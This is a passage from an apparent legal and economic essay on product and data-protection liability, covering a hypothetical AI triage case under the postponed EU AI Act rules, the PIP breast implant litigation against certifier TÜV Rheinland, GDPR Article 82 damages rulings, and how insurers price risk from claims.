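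Suppose first that the developer put the software on the market after those requirements took effect. The man sues and shows the court the recording of his call and the time the ambulance arrived. This makes his claim plausible, so the court orders the developer to hand over its logs and test reports. They show that the feature wrongly ranked 9 percent of urgent calls from people with his accent as minor, although the developer had declared an error rate of 2 percent. His lawyer argues that this breaches the Act's accuracy requirement, which exists partly to protect people's health. The court presumes both a defect and the causal link, because ranking an urgent call as minor typically delays the ambulance, and a delay typically leads to more heart damage. The developer can still try to prove that the damage happened in the first few minutes, before any ambulance could have come. If the developer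 had kept no logs, the man could have relied on that breach instead.

Suppose the developer put the same software on the market in early 2027 and the man made his call that summer. The EU has postponed the high-risk requirements until December 2027 or later (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The accuracy requirement has been enacted but is not yet mandatory, so the developer has not breached it and the presumption does not apply.

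The man still has a claim. He can argue that a caller may expect better from a system meant to save lives, and he can point to the postponed requirement as a sign of what specialists considered achievable. He can also ask for evidence, but a court can only order the developer to disclose what it has, and a developer with no duty to keep logs or test different accents may have no logs or test results. The wrong ranking is not an obvious malfunction like an exploding bottle, since human operators misjudge calls too. He will probably fall back on the presumption for complex cases, which requires him to show that a defect is likely. To do that, he needs an expert to test the software, and the expert may have to use a later version that behaves differently. A firm with a strong case might settle the first claim within months, but a lawyer might decline the second because the expert would cost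 too much.

If a call in 2027 was not logged, nobody can recreate that evidence once the postponed rule applies. Postponing a safety rule by sixteen months can therefore weaken claims for years afterwards, even though the liability law has not changed.

Postponement matters less where other safety rules already cover the product. If the software were a medical device, the man could look for a breach of the EU's device rules, which have applied since 2021. Postponement most disadvantages people injured by products that only the postponed rule would have covered.

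### Cheaper claims and older standards

Linking liability to safety rules makes claims cheaper, because the two sides can argue about a measurement instead of a whole design. Makers also learn in advance at least some of what a court will expect, which should improve safety in new fields if Kolstad and colleagues are right. *Product liability extended*, a note from the German chambers of commerce (DIHK), predicts that people will become more willing to sue. If the earlier law left many victims unable to prove good claims, some increase in lawsuits would be desirable.

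However, a court that relies on old rules may apply an outdated idea of safety. This is a serious problem for a technology that changes quickly, because officials have to write the first rules when they know least about it. A company with a certificate will argue that it did what the experts asked, and judges may find that persuasive even where the law does not require them to accept it. A rule meant as a minimum would then become the most that companies have to do, even after liability had arrived. The European directive guards against this better than the Texas presumption does, because a victim can argue that people may expect more safety than the rule required and does not first have to prove the rule inadequate.

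An outdated rule can also hurt a maker with a better product. If a mandatory requirement describes an older design, a new and safer design that departs from it violates the rule, and a court may presume the product defective. The maker can rebut the presumption, but only by paying for the expert evidence that the rule was supposed to make unnecessary. A general requirement avoids this problem because any safe design satisfies it, but general requirements also help victims least. Legislators who expect liability to come later therefore have to decide how specific to make the safety rules before they see any lawsuits.

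## Who is sued when the manufacturer cannot pay: the PIP breast implants

Safety rules can make a claim easier to prove, but a victim who proves it against a bankrupt company still collects nothing. Hundreds of thousands of women faced that problem after the collapse in 2010 of Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a breast implant maker in the south of France. European law had required an outside certifier to check PIP's work. That certifier, the German company TÜV Rheinland, was still in business, so thousands of the women sued it.

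### A cheaper gel

PIP was certified to fill its implants with a medical silicone gel from the American manufacturer NuSil. From October 2002, according to the French criminal investigation, it filled many of them with a cheaper gel made from industrial silicone. Verbruggen and van Leeuwen explain in *The Liability of Notified Bodies under the EU's New Approach* that PIP did this at random, so a woman could learn what was in her implants only by having them removed. The French medical newspaper Le Quotidien du Médecin reports that PIP sold nearly a million implants between 2001 and 2010, and that an estimated 400,000 women were victims, mostly in Latin America.

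French health inspectors discovered the substitution in March 2010, and PIP went into liquidation two weeks later. The health ministry advised women to have the implants removed as a precaution. More than half of the 30,000 women in France with PIP implants had them removed by 2015, and 7,500 of those women had suffered a problem such as a leak, an infection or inflammation. An appeal court sentenced PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, to four years in prison in 2016, partly for defrauding TÜV.

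Suing PIP was pointless, so some women sued its insurer. According to Neumann, in *Der Fall „TÜV Rheinland, Allianz*, the policy covered only harm in France, and the EU's Court of Justice upheld that limit in 2020. Other women sued their doctors, their clinics or the national health agency. TÜV was an attractive defendant because the 1993 directive on medical devices required notified bodies like it to carry liability insurance, while no European law yet required the same of manufacturers, which might have no money.

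### What TÜV had to check

TÜV began certifying PIP in 1997. Its main task was to approve PIP's quality system, the procedures meant to ensure that every implant matched the approved design. When the EU moved breast implants into the highest risk class in 2003, TÜV also had to examine the design file, and it certified the design in March 2004. It then had to inspect the factory from time to time. The directive allowed surprise visits and product tests but did not expressly require either.

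The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017* (2017) records that TÜV made eight visits to the factory between 1998 and 2008 and announced all of them in advance. Before each visit, PIP switched production back to the approved gel and hid the traces of the unapproved one. TÜV never ordered tests on the implants themselves.

The lawsuits therefore depended on whether the law required certifiers to make surprise visits or only to follow the ordinary routine, as TÜV had. TÜV had failed if surprise visits were required, but otherwise it had done enough and PIP had deceived it.

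### The Schmitt ruling

Elisabeth Schmitt received PIP implants in Germany in December 2008 and had them removed in 2012. She sued TÜV for €40,000 in non-material damages, arguing that checking PIP's invoices and delivery notes would have exposed the fraud. The first court rejected her claim in 2013. It found that she had not proved any harm or shown that her own implants contained industrial silicone, and that TÜV had broken no duty.

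The appeal court went further, holding that certification served only to get a product onto the market, so TÜV owed patients nothing. Under German law, much as in American negligence per se, a person can claim for breach of a statute only if it was meant to protect people like her. Germany's highest civil court, the Bundesgerichtshof, therefore asked the EU's Court of Justice what certification was for.

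The Court of Justice ruled in February 2017 that a notified body's work is meant to protect patients. It found no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records. But a notified body that sees evidence that a device may break the rules must take every step needed to do its job, which can include any of those checks. National law determines whether a careless notified body must compensate patients, as long as it does not make claims practically impossible.

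The court accepted that certification protects patients but did not give them a right to sue. It relied on a 2004 case in which it had held that a duty to supervise banks for the benefit of depositors did not entitle depositors to damages. The certifiers' duty to insure themselves did not imply a right for patients to sue either. Verbruggen and van Leeuwen call the distinction between protecting patients and letting them sue "somewhat artificial". They also point out that the bank case differed because the main aim of that legislation was to create a single licence for banks, not to protect customers.

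Schmitt still lost her case in June 2017, when the Bundesgerichtshof decided that, on the facts she was able to present, TÜV neither knew nor should have known about the fraud before she received her implants.

Other patients could still sue in Germany after that judgment. In the Bundesgerichtshof's *Haftung der vom Hersteller fehlerhafter Silikonbrustimplantate beauftragten Benannten Stelle gegenüber Patientinnen* (2020), a health insurer sought €50,287.15 from TÜV for replacement operations on 26 women. The court held that a certifier can be liable to patients for breaking its legal duties, and sent the case back to the appeal court in Nuremberg to decide whether TÜV had broken any. German patients who sue a certifier have to prove that it missed a warning sign.

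### The missing gel

French courts reached a different result, after changing direction several times.

| Date | Court | Result |
|---|---|---|
| November 2013 | Toulon commercial court | TÜV liable; about €3,000 each in interim damages in a case brought by 1,599 women |
| July 2015 | Aix-en-Provence appeal court | TÜV not liable; 2013 judgment reversed |
| January 2017 | Toulon commercial court | TÜV liable; €3,000 each in a new case brought by more than 20,000 women |
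| October 2018 | Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court | 2015 judgment overturned; case sent to Paris |
| February 2021 | Aix-en-Provence appeal court | TÜV liable; €3,000 each for 13,456 women, 6,205 claims rejected |
| May 2021 | Paris appeal court | TÜV liable for a limited period; €3,000 to €6,000 each |
| May 2023 | Cour de cassation | TÜV's fault confirmed; questions of period and compensation sent to Lyon |

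The payments are advances, and the final sums depend on a medical assessment of each woman. After the 2015 reversal, women who had already received money faced having to pay it back, as their lawyer complained to Le Quotidien du Médecin.

The Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence ruled for TÜV in 2015 because the directive did not require product tests and nothing in PIP's information seemed to call for extra checks. The same court ruled against TÜV six years later. Its *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon* (2021) explains that TÜV should have compared the gel PIP bought with the implants it made. In 2004 PIP bought no approved gel but made about 20,000 implants, as many as in the previous three years combined.

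TÜV objected that nobody had a reason to make that comparison. PIP bought many materials for many products, so an auditor would have had to pick out the orders for one gel, work out how much of it the implants needed, and allow for old stock and cancelled orders. Under *Schmitt* a certifier had to do this only after a warning sign, and TÜV said it had seen none. It added that, according to a report by the French health authorities, PIP implants had ruptured at a rate similar to other makers' until late 2009.

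In the Cour de cassation's *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), the judges answered that the warning sign was in papers the auditors had already looked at. The auditors had told criminal investigators that checking the supply of raw materials was one of the first steps in an audit, and they had checked PIP's purchasing department several times from November 2004. A year without any gel purchases was an obvious anomaly that justified a surprise visit. Such a visit would have exposed the fraud, because the staff hid the industrial gel only when they knew an audit was coming. TÜV could also have asked NuSil how much gel it had delivered.

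Accounts differ on how well PIP hid its use of unapproved gel. Verbruggen and van Leeuwen write that it falsified invoices to make it appear that it had bought the expected amount of medical gel. The French courts accepted the investigators' finding that PIP deleted its purchases of unapproved gel from its computer records but did not alter the figures for approved gel. The case against TÜV depends heavily on this difference, because TÜV could easily have noticed records showing no purchases of approved gel but might have missed forged invoices.

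The German courts assumed that TÜV had never inspected PIP's business records and so had seen nothing suspicious. In France, TÜV was held liable partly because the auditors admitted they had looked at the purchasing accounts. If a certifier's duty to investigate begins only with a warning sign, checking fewer records can therefore protect it from liability.

### The same implant, different outcomes

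The Cour de cassation ruled that TÜV was at fault but left open which women it must compensate. The Aix court had held TÜV responsible from April 2001, before the fraud began, and the Cour de cassation quashed that part of the ruling as contradictory. It also quashed the Paris court's decision to limit TÜV's liability to the period from September 2006 to April 2010, which had excluded several hundred women, among them Colombians, Venezuelans and Britons. If the Lyon court holds TÜV liable only from the audit of November 2004, a woman who received industrial silicone in 2003 may get nothing from it.

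Smaller differences also decided who received money. In 2021 the Aix court turned away 6,205 women because they had not produced documents showing that they had the implant model TÜV certified. According to the Cour d'appel de Paris (2021), some women got €3,000 and others €6,000 partly because their lawyers had asked for different things. The appeal court in Versailles rejected claims from more than 200 women living in Sweden, but the Cour de cassation overturned that decision as well.

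A woman's nationality mattered less than where she sued. Victims from 14 countries joined the Toulon case of 2017, and a Brazilian who joined a French case could receive an advance, while Schmitt, who sued in Germany, did not receive one. Thousands of individual medical assessments were still under way in May 2023, thirteen years after the discovery. TÜV's lawyer said then that the rulings raised more questions than they answered. In two further PIP rulings, in January and June 2024, the Cour de cassation again accepted that a certifier can be liable for not making surprise visits when the facts called for them (Bandon-Tourret and Clarac, 2025, in *Product Liability and Safety 2025*).

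### Whether certifiers should pay

The manufacturer chooses the certifier and pays it. The Bundesgerichtshof worried that if only the manufacturer could sue, the certifier would have a reason to be lenient, because it would risk a breach of contract claim for being too strict but no claim for being too lax. If patients can sue, the certifier also risks a claim for being too lax. The same reasoning applies to any auditor chosen by the company it audits, including future auditors of AI developers.

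That cost was absent for most of this period. The EU's highest court did not explain what certifiers had to do about warning signs until 2017, seven years after PIP closed. Whatever TÜV expected to owe patients when it planned its visits in 2004, it could not have known what the French courts would later decide.

TÜV's lawyer complained that PIP, which was responsible for the deception, was absent from the case, and that the claimants were pursuing a company that had only checked PIP's procedures. The Bundesgerichtshof accepted part of this argument, saying that the risk of a manufacturer going bankrupt does not by itself justify claims against someone else. It allowed claims because a certifier has its own continuing duty to protect patients. German law already made importers who failed to inspect samples liable alongside manufacturers, and a public authority that approved devices could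 be liable for its own mistakes, so it made little sense to exempt a private company doing similar work.

The Aix court made TÜV and its French subsidiary jointly responsible for the women's losses. A drawback of sharing responsibility this way is that, when the manufacturer has no money, a certifier that overlooked a fraud may have to pay as much as the fraudster would have.

A second objection is that certifiers are poorly placed to catch fraud. Verbruggen and van Leeuwen note that certification relies on firms being willing to follow the rules, and that announced visits are very unlikely to expose a firm that isn't. PIP deceived the French authorities as well. Fault-based liability allows for this, since a certifier that acted carefully owes nothing even if it was fooled. But a court judges that care years later, when it already knows which evidence pointed to the fraud. An accounting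 gap that looks obvious in a judgment may have been one of hundreds of figures the auditor saw that day.

The most far-reaching objection to liability is that it could drive certifiers out of the market. In 2018 the victims' lawyer put the possible bill at €6 billion, or €15,000 for each of 400,000 women, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin. If a certifier thought it had a one in 10,000 chance each year (an invented figure) of carelessly missing a fraud that size, its expected cost would be €600,000 a year from a single client. It could raise its fee to cover this, check more, or refuse the client. The retreat of implant suppliers after the DuPont lawsuits suggests that refusal is a real possibility.

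However, €600,000 a year comes to about €6 for each of the roughly 100,000 implants that PIP sold annually. A manufacturer could pass that on to its customers. The certifier could also reduce the cost, since a surprise visit that halved the risk would be worth €300,000 a year to it. Higher fees would fall mainly on makers whose factories are hard to check, which is where they do some good. The calculation assumes that the certifier could pay a €6 billion bill.

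How the lawsuits have affected certifiers is harder to determine because lawmakers changed certifiers' duties while the cases were going on. The 2017 Medical Device Regulation requires notified bodies to make a surprise visit at least once every five years and to take samples. They must also verify that the quantity of raw materials matches the number of devices produced, a check that would have exposed PIP. These duties apply whether or not anyone can sue the certifiers. The Regulation also tightened the requirements on their independence and staff, so liability would not necessarily be the cause of a rise in fees or a fall in the number of certifiers after 2017.

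Stricter rules do not seem to have settled the matter. The reinsurer Gen Re observed in 2019 that, for many devices with a CE mark, no one had ever thoroughly examined the product itself. The French medical journal Prescrire calls for courts to order the release of clinical data held by manufacturers and notified bodies, much of which patients cannot see.

Under the Regulation, as under the directive before it, national law decides whether a patient can sue a certifier. But the Regulation makes a claim easier to prove. A certifier that skips the comparison of materials and devices now breaks a specific duty, so a patient no longer has to show that something in the accounts should have made the certifier suspicious.

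## Data protection: a right to compensation that took decades to use

Since 1995, European law has given people a right to compensation when a company misuses their personal data, but hardly anyone used it for more than twenty years. Although the company can usually pay, people tend to find it hard to say what they have lost. Women with PIP implants had the opposite problem, an obvious injury but a manufacturer with no money.

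### Why few people claimed

Under Article 23 of the 1995 Data Protection Directive, people had to claim compensation from the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data. The controller could escape liability by proving it was not responsible for what had happened. This moved part of the burden of proof to the controller almost thirty years before product liability law did something similar.

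The right was hard to use because the directive did not define "damage". Someone whose bank leaks her salary may feel embarrassed for weeks without losing any money. Under Britain's Data Protection Act 1998, she could normally claim for distress only if she had also suffered other damage. The Court of Appeal set that condition aside in 2015. German data protection law allowed compensation for distress only from public bodies, and only for serious violations.

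Where people did lose money, the sums were often too small to justify a lawsuit. If a leak costs each of 100,000 people €80, the total is €8 million, but none of them will pay a lawyer €500 to recover €80. Suing together would have spread the legal fees, but few member states had a procedure for claiming damages as a group.

People could also complain to the national data protection authority, which could order a company to change its practices but could not award them any money. Some authorities could not punish the company either. Britain's regulator had no power to fine until 2010, and then only up to £500,000. *Access to data protection remedies in EU Member States* (2014), by the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, found that people who sought a remedy mostly went to these authorities. Few went to court, which was slower and more expensive and required specialist lawyers, who were scarce.

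Article 82 of the GDPR replaced Article 23 in 2018. It expressly covers non-material damage and binds companies directly, without the need for a national statute. A recital adds that courts should interpret "damage" broadly and that victims should receive full and effective compensation.

Many national judges carried on much as before. German courts dismissed claims because the harm was minor, according to a note on the legal news site JD Supra, and Panopticon's *GDPR compensation claims* describes similar scepticism among British judges. An article in EU Law Live attributes this to national courts' habit of reading new European rules through their own traditional standards. That changed only after a series of cases at the EU's courts in Luxembourg.

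### Upset without a minimum

The first case came from Austria. From 2017 the postal company Österreichische Post used an algorithm to estimate Austrians' political leanings from social and demographic data, and sold the results for targeted advertising. It inferred that one man had a strong affinity with a particular party. The company did not share this inference with anyone, but he had not agreed to the use of his data, and he said it had caused him great upset and a feeling of exposure. He asked for €1,000 in compensation. An Austrian appeal court refused because his feelings did not reach a "threshold of seriousness". He was a lawyer and represented himself, which probably helps explain how such a small claim reached the EU's highest court.

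In *Österreichische Post* (2023), the Court of Justice of the EU set three conditions for compensation: a breach of the GDPR, damage, and a causal link between them. A breach alone is not enough, because the word "damage" in Article 82 would then be redundant. But the damage does not have to be serious, because the GDPR sets no minimum and national courts would each have set a different one. Claimants still have to prove that they suffered damage, and national law determines how much compensation they receive.

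This left judges without a definition of non-material damage, and one academic called the ruling "rather disappointing" for that reason. The court clarified part of this in December 2023, in a case about a hack of Bulgaria's tax agency that had exposed the data of millions of people. It held that fear of future misuse can count as damage, and that the agency had to prove its security had been adequate.

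In *IP v Quirin Privatbank AG* (2025), the Court of Justice of the EU considered the case of a man who had applied for a job at a German bank. A bank employee mistakenly sent a message rejecting his salary demands to one of his former colleagues. A court in Darmstadt awarded him €1,000, but an appeal court in Frankfurt overturned the award. The Court of Justice said that fear and annoyance count as damage if the claimant proves that the breach caused them. It also accepted that a very small sum, or an apology where national law allows it, can be enough if it fully compensates for a minor harm.

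The same judgment limits how far damages can deter companies. In 2023 the court had observed that the right to compensation is likely to discourage further breaches. In 2025 it said that damages under Article 82 serve only to compensate, so judges may not raise the sum because the company acted deliberately. Schmitz proposed making up for victims who never sue by multiplying the damages of those who do, but courts cannot do this under the GDPR, so if one victim in a hundred claims, the company pays for about one percent of the harm.

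### A hundred euros for lost control

In 2018 and 2019, unknown people collected data through Facebook's friend search by guessing phone numbers, which the site matched to accounts. Data on more than 500 million users appeared online in April 2021, according to the law firm DLA Piper. One German user sued for €1,000. The regional court in Bonn awarded him €250, but the appeal court in Cologne awarded nothing, because he had only lost control of his data and had suffered no further psychological effect (2B Advice's *Facebook scraping* (2024) describes both rulings).

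Insurance Journal's *Facebook Users Affected by Data Breach Eligible for Compensation* (2024) reported that thousands of Germans were making similar demands. Germany had just passed a law for such situations, which lets the Bundesgerichtshof choose one case for a leading decision and answer its legal questions even if the parties settle. Without the law, a company could avoid a likely unfavourable precedent by settling with the claimant. In *Leitentscheidungsverfahren zu Ansprüchen aufgrund eines Scraping-Vorfalls bei Facebook* (2024), the Bundesgerichtshof chose the Facebook case one week after the date of the new law.

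On 18 November 2024 the judges ruled that losing control of personal data is damage in itself. The user did not have to show that anyone had misused the data or that he had worried about it. According to heise online, the judges saw no legal objection to compensation "in the order of 100 euros". They sent the case back to Cologne and indicated that Facebook had broken the GDPR by making users searchable to everyone by default. Taylor Wessing (2024), a law firm, said the user could also get his pre-trial legal fees and a declaration covering future losses. Those fees could easily exceed €100.

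The ruling made matters clearer for claimants, although Clyde & Co's *German Federal Court of Justice on GDPR mass actions* (2024) summed it up as "all clarity gone!" Awarding each user roughly the same sum makes a claim cheap to bring, because nobody has to examine how each user felt.

The Bundesgerichtshof defended its position a year later, in a case about a music streaming service. A contractor had kept copies of users' data after its contract ended, and the data turned up for sale on the dark web. *GDPR damages for loss of control in the EU* (Allnutt and Becker, 2026) describes how the judges addressed the argument against them. In several languages, the Court of Justice had written that loss of control can "cause" damage, which suggests that the damage is something else. But the Court of Justice had also said that victims need not show any further tangible consequence. The German judges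 reasoned that this left nothing except the loss of control itself for the damage to consist of. They added that earlier hacks of the same data could affect only the amount of compensation.

A court in Erfurt asked the Court of Justice whether a brief loss of control over personal data is damage, but that case ended in February 2026 without an answer. A ruling the next month came close to answering the question. It listed loss of control as a form of non-material damage, provided that the claimant actually suffered it.

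### Four hundred euros for an IP address

In *Bindl v Commission*, a man living in Germany sued the European Commission, the EU's executive, under a law that applies much the same data rules to EU institutions. In March 2022 he had signed up for an event on a Commission website by clicking "Sign in with Facebook". This sent his IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection, to Meta in the United States. At the time the Commission had no decision declaring American data protection adequate, and it had arranged no other safeguard.

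According to the Court of Justice of the EU's *The General Court orders the Commission to pay damages to a visitor* (2025), the judges found that the transfer had left the visitor uncertain about what was happening to his data, and awarded him the €400 he had asked for. They rejected his complaints about Amazon's network because one connection had gone only as far as Munich and he had made another look as if it came from the United States. McCann FitzGerald's *Signposts from Luxembourg* notes that this was the first award by an EU court for an unlawful transfer of data, and that the case went to appeal.

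### Claims the courts turned away

Other rulings have held that a breach alone does not entitle someone to compensation under Article 82. Wery (2026), in *Violation du RGPD*, reports a French case about an employee of the bank Natixis who had deliberately clicked on six of its fake phishing emails and created more than 1,000 fake accounts to rig an internal competition. The bank broke the GDPR in identifying him. An appeal court accepted the evidence anyway but awarded him €5,000 because a breach "necessarily" causes harm. The Cour de cassation quashed the award, ruling that he had to prove a concrete loss.

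The Court of Justice of the EU's *A request for access to one's own personal data* (2026) concerns a man in Austria who subscribed to the newsletter of a family-run German optician. Thirteen days later he asked for a copy of the data it held on him, and when the optician refused, he demanded at least €1,000 in compensation. The optician said reports showed he had done this to one company after another. The court held that a company may refuse even a first request if it proves that the person made it only to manufacture a claim. It also held that people cannot be compensated for harm that results mainly from their own conduct.

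Stronger evidence of harm can bring much more than €100. In November 2026, *Kvinde får godtgørelse efter offentliggørelse af hemmeligt nummer* (2026), a notice from the Danish data regulator Datatilsynet, reported that a complaints board for telecoms customers had awarded 20,000 kroner (about €2,700) to a woman who had a well-founded fear after her secret phone number was published. Bringing a claim to the board is much cheaper than going to court.

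### Suing for millions of people at once

A British case shows what happens when courts require individual proof in a mass claim. Richard Lloyd, a consumer campaigner, sued Google under the 1998 Act's rules implementing Article 23 for secretly tracking more than four million iPhone users in 2011 and 2012. He sought the same sum for each user and suggested £750, or about £3 billion in total.

Britain's highest court rejected Lloyd's claim against Google in November 2021. Monckton Chambers' *Representative actions & data protection* (2021) explains that the Data Protection Act did not compensate people for loss of control without financial damage or distress, so a court would have to assess each person separately. Lloyd could have sued on everyone's behalf just to establish that Google had broken the law. Damages would then have required group or individual claims, as Panopticon's *Representation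 of the people* (2021) notes. SCL's *Supreme Court finds for Google and reverses Court of Appeal decision* reports the judge's explanation that Lloyd did not do this because proving each person's loss would have made the case uneconomic. The German court's approach avoids this problem by allowing something close to the flat sum Lloyd wanted.

British courts have yet to settle whether harm must reach a minimum level of seriousness to qualify for compensation under the GDPR, which Britain kept after leaving the EU. The UK Supreme Court's *Michael Farley and 431 others (Respondents) v Paymaster (1836) Limited* (2026) concerns 432 current and former police officers whose pension statements went to old addresses. Only fourteen could argue that somebody had opened the envelope. A judge threw out the other claims, and the Court of Appeal revived them in 2025. The justices heard the appeal on that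 question in October 2026 and have not yet ruled.

In the EU, the GDPR let people authorise a non-profit group to claim for them. It also let member states allow such groups to act without anyone's authorisation, but not to seek damages. Since June 2023, the Representative Actions Directive of 2020 has required every member state to let approved consumer bodies seek compensation for groups of consumers, including for breaches of the GDPR. States may choose whether consumers must opt in or are included unless they opt out. Only three of the 27 had passed the necessary laws by the December 2022 deadline, a worse record than with the product liability directive in 1988.

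Whether people must sign up or opt out makes a large difference to the size of a claim. Under a Dutch law that has automatically included residents since 2020, a foundation sued the software companies Oracle and Salesforce on behalf of about ten million internet users. A court dismissed the case in 2021, partly because the 75,000 people who had clicked a support button could not be identified, but an appeal court revived it in 2024. In Germany, where people have to register, the national consumer federation filed a collective action against Meta within weeks of the Facebook ruling. The directive covers consumers, so it probably would not help people like the Sussex police officers, whose data was mishandled by their employer's pension administrator.

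Some claimants want a measure of loss that does not depend on feelings. The Court of Justice of the EU's *A social network is not free when you pay with your data* (2026) summarises an opinion by court adviser Laila Medina that people who let a social network exploit their data are paying for the service. The case is about advertising, not damages, and the judges need not follow her, but a court that treats data as payment could ask what the data was worth. A British competition claim for millions of Facebook users seeks "user damages" of this kind, and Law360's *Meta Fails To Cut Novel Damages From Facebook Data Claim* reports that Meta has lost an appeal to exclude them.

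### Fines against damages

Under the GDPR, a regulator can fine a company up to €20 million or 4 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Ireland's regulator, which supervises Meta for the EU, fined the company €1.2 billion in May 2023 for sending Europeans' data to the United States. Bindl received €400 in compensation for one similar transfer.

Ireland fined Meta €265 million over the Facebook scraping case in November 2022, about 50 cents per affected user worldwide. Taylor Wessing (2025) calculated that if all six million affected Germans claimed €100 each, Meta would owe €600 million before legal costs, more than twice the fine. But that would never happen without an automatic group claim. If one in a hundred sued, damages would total €6 million. At €100 each, about 2.65 million people, or 44 percent of those affected in Germany, would have to claim for damages to match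 the fine.

A smaller organisation may owe more in damages than in fines. Suppose a clinic leaks the files of 10,000 patients and the regulator fines it €50,000. At the German rate, it could owe €1 million in damages. So damages probably add most to the incentives of organisations that regulators would treat leniently, provided victims find out about the breach and can claim cheaply.

### How firms behaved under the GDPR

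The GDPR's early years come close to a natural experiment in strict rules with few damages claims. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and colleagues, 2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's store from 2016 to 2019. It found that the GDPR led about a third of the available apps to leave, and that the number of new apps halved in the following quarters. *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2021) found that young technology companies in the EU attracted fewer investment deals than those in the United States, with the strongest effect on the newest firms and those that depended on data.

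Companies that stayed used less data. *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses records from a large cloud computing provider. After the GDPR, European firms stored 26 percent less data than comparable American firms and processed 15 percent less.

Some of the changes that websites made when the GDPR took effect did not last. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, tracked more than 27,000 websites' use of outside technology suppliers, such as advertising and analytics firms. In the week after the GDPR took effect, websites cut their use of these suppliers by 15 percent for European visitors, mostly by dropping small ones, which left Google and Facebook with a larger share. By the end of 2018 overall use had recovered, but use of advertising suppliers, the category that regulators examined most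 closely, had not. This fits the prediction that firms do what they expect somebody to check, although websites may also have returned to their suppliers once they had worked out how to ask for consent.

These studies provide almost no evidence about the effect of liability. Article 82 and the larger fines took effect on the same day for every company in the EU, so comparing European with American firms measures their combined effect. Most of the data comes from 2018 and 2019, when courts were still dismissing small claims. Liability may also have had an effect then, because companies did not know in May 2018 how the courts would rule, and some may have feared lawsuits that never came. The studies also count apps, deals and gigabytes rather than people harmed, so they can't show whether an app's departure hurt or helped its users. A better test of liability would compare how often companies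 with mostly German users and similar companies elsewhere lost data before and after the Facebook ruling of November 2024.

### A second enforcer or a flood of small claims

Privacy campaigners see damages claims as a necessary addition to enforcement by regulators. In 2022, an adviser to the Court of Justice proposed denying compensation for mere upset. Schrems argued against this in *No non-material damages for GDPR violations (C-300/21)?*, and his organisation noyb warned that the court might "severely limit enforcement". Regulators are slow, and some have few staff for the number of companies they supervise. Of the 890 cases that noyb lists, 408 are still pending. Courts can hear damages claims without waiting for a regulator, and the threat of a claim also puts pressure on companies that no regulator is watching.

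Business groups worry about mass claims over trivial harm. Harris-Davison (2026), in *Businesses could face flood of 'trivial' compensation claims over GDPR worries*, described the fear that the police officers' case would lead to a "raft" of them. The man with the newsletters shows that the worry has some basis. Small claims are also not cheap to defend, and a company facing 50,000 of them may settle even if it did nothing wrong.

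The dispute is partly about how to count small harms. A harm worth €100 is trivial to one person but serious when six million people suffer it, and Shavell expected lawsuits to miss harm spread this thinly. The objection is stronger if most of those people lost nothing they would notice, because a flat €100 is then closer to a fine paid to the victims, and the Court of Justice says damages must not be a fine. The campaigners have the stronger argument for now, because only a tiny share of those affected claim and courts have shown that they can reject contrived cases. An automatic group claim with a flat sum would change that, because it would cover everyone affected, including those who never cared.

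Latvia may have to decide what to do about a case of that size. In August 2026 hackers took data on 1.2 million people from the country's road traffic directorate, which had not followed several mandatory security requirements. Daily Baltic's *EU judge says CSDD data breach victims deserve compensation* (2026) reported that Ineta Ziemele, a Latvian judge at the Court of Justice, said in a television interview that all of them have a right to compensation. The court's own rulings, however, require each claimant to prove some damage. Ziemele also said that the courts could not cope if everyone sued, and suggested waiving vehicle inspection fees instead. At the German rate, compensation would total €120 million, and because the directorate is a public body, much of the money would come from the people it was meant to compensate.

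## Why insurers need claims before they can price safety

Liability insurers pay most of the damages that accident victims receive, about 90 percent by some estimates that Trout cites. For many companies, then, the cost of carelessness is any increase in their insurance premiums. An insurer can make companies safer by charging careless firms more than careful ones, but only if it can tell them apart.

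### From claims to prices

A company buys liability insurance to pass a loss on to somebody else, and it faces that loss only if victims can sue and win. The insurer learns from their claims how often each kind of product injures people and how much an injury costs. It can then set a price for each customer, insist on certain precautions and refuse firms that won't take them.

Insurance can make accidents more likely, because a firm that no longer pays for them has less reason to prevent them. Economists call this moral hazard. Insurers limit it partly with a deductible, the first part of each loss, which the customer pays.

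The dangerous maker in the earlier invented example shows both effects. It expects to owe 0.5 million euros in damages if it takes the care the safety rule requires (level B) and 0.2 million if it goes one step further (level C), which costs an extra 0.25 million. Suppose an insurer covers all the damages and charges exactly what it expects to pay out. If the insurer can see which level the maker chose, the maker goes to C because that cuts its premium by 0.3 million. If the insurer can't see this, it charges the same for both levels, and the maker stops at B. Without insurance, a maker rich enough to pay the damages would have chosen C. Insurance that ignores the product's quality therefore leaves the public with 0.9 million euros more expected harm than no insurance would.

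An insurer needs data on many products before it can tell that one design is safer than another. In the example, one accident in three leads to a payment. A hundred products at level B would bring fewer than two paid claims on average, and a hundred at level C fewer than one, so chance could easily hide that level C is safer. With a thousand of each, the insurer would expect about 17 paid claims at level B and 7 at level C, a difference that is easier to detect.

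During a gap between safety rules and liability, insurers see no claims and no payouts, however many people get hurt. Companies have little reason to buy cover against claims that nobody can bring, so insurers have few customers to learn from. A regulator may hold accident reports that would help if published, but they don't show how often victims win or how much courts award.

When liability arrives, companies want cover just when insurers know least about the risk. An insurer can then refuse cover, exclude the new risk from its ordinary policies, or agree to pay only a small amount. It can also base its price on something other than claims, such as the customer's turnover or a certificate of compliance. In the example, a certificate is a poor guide because every maker has to reach level B and so has one. An insurer that relies on it can turn away firms that break the rule but cannot reward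 a firm that does more.

### The insurer that had to cover PIP

Insurers turned down the French breast implant maker PIP even though it had certificates from TÜV Rheinland. Since 2002 French law had required makers of health products to carry insurance against injuring patients. A company refused twice could apply to a public pricing office, which set the premium at which an insurer had to cover it. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *TUV Rheinland LGA Products and Allianz IARD* (2020) recounts that after several refusals the office ordered the insurer AGF, which later became part of Allianz, to cover PIP for a year from June 2005. When this cover began, PIP had been using unapproved gel for more than two years. The policy was extended several times. The judges did not record why the other insurers had refused.

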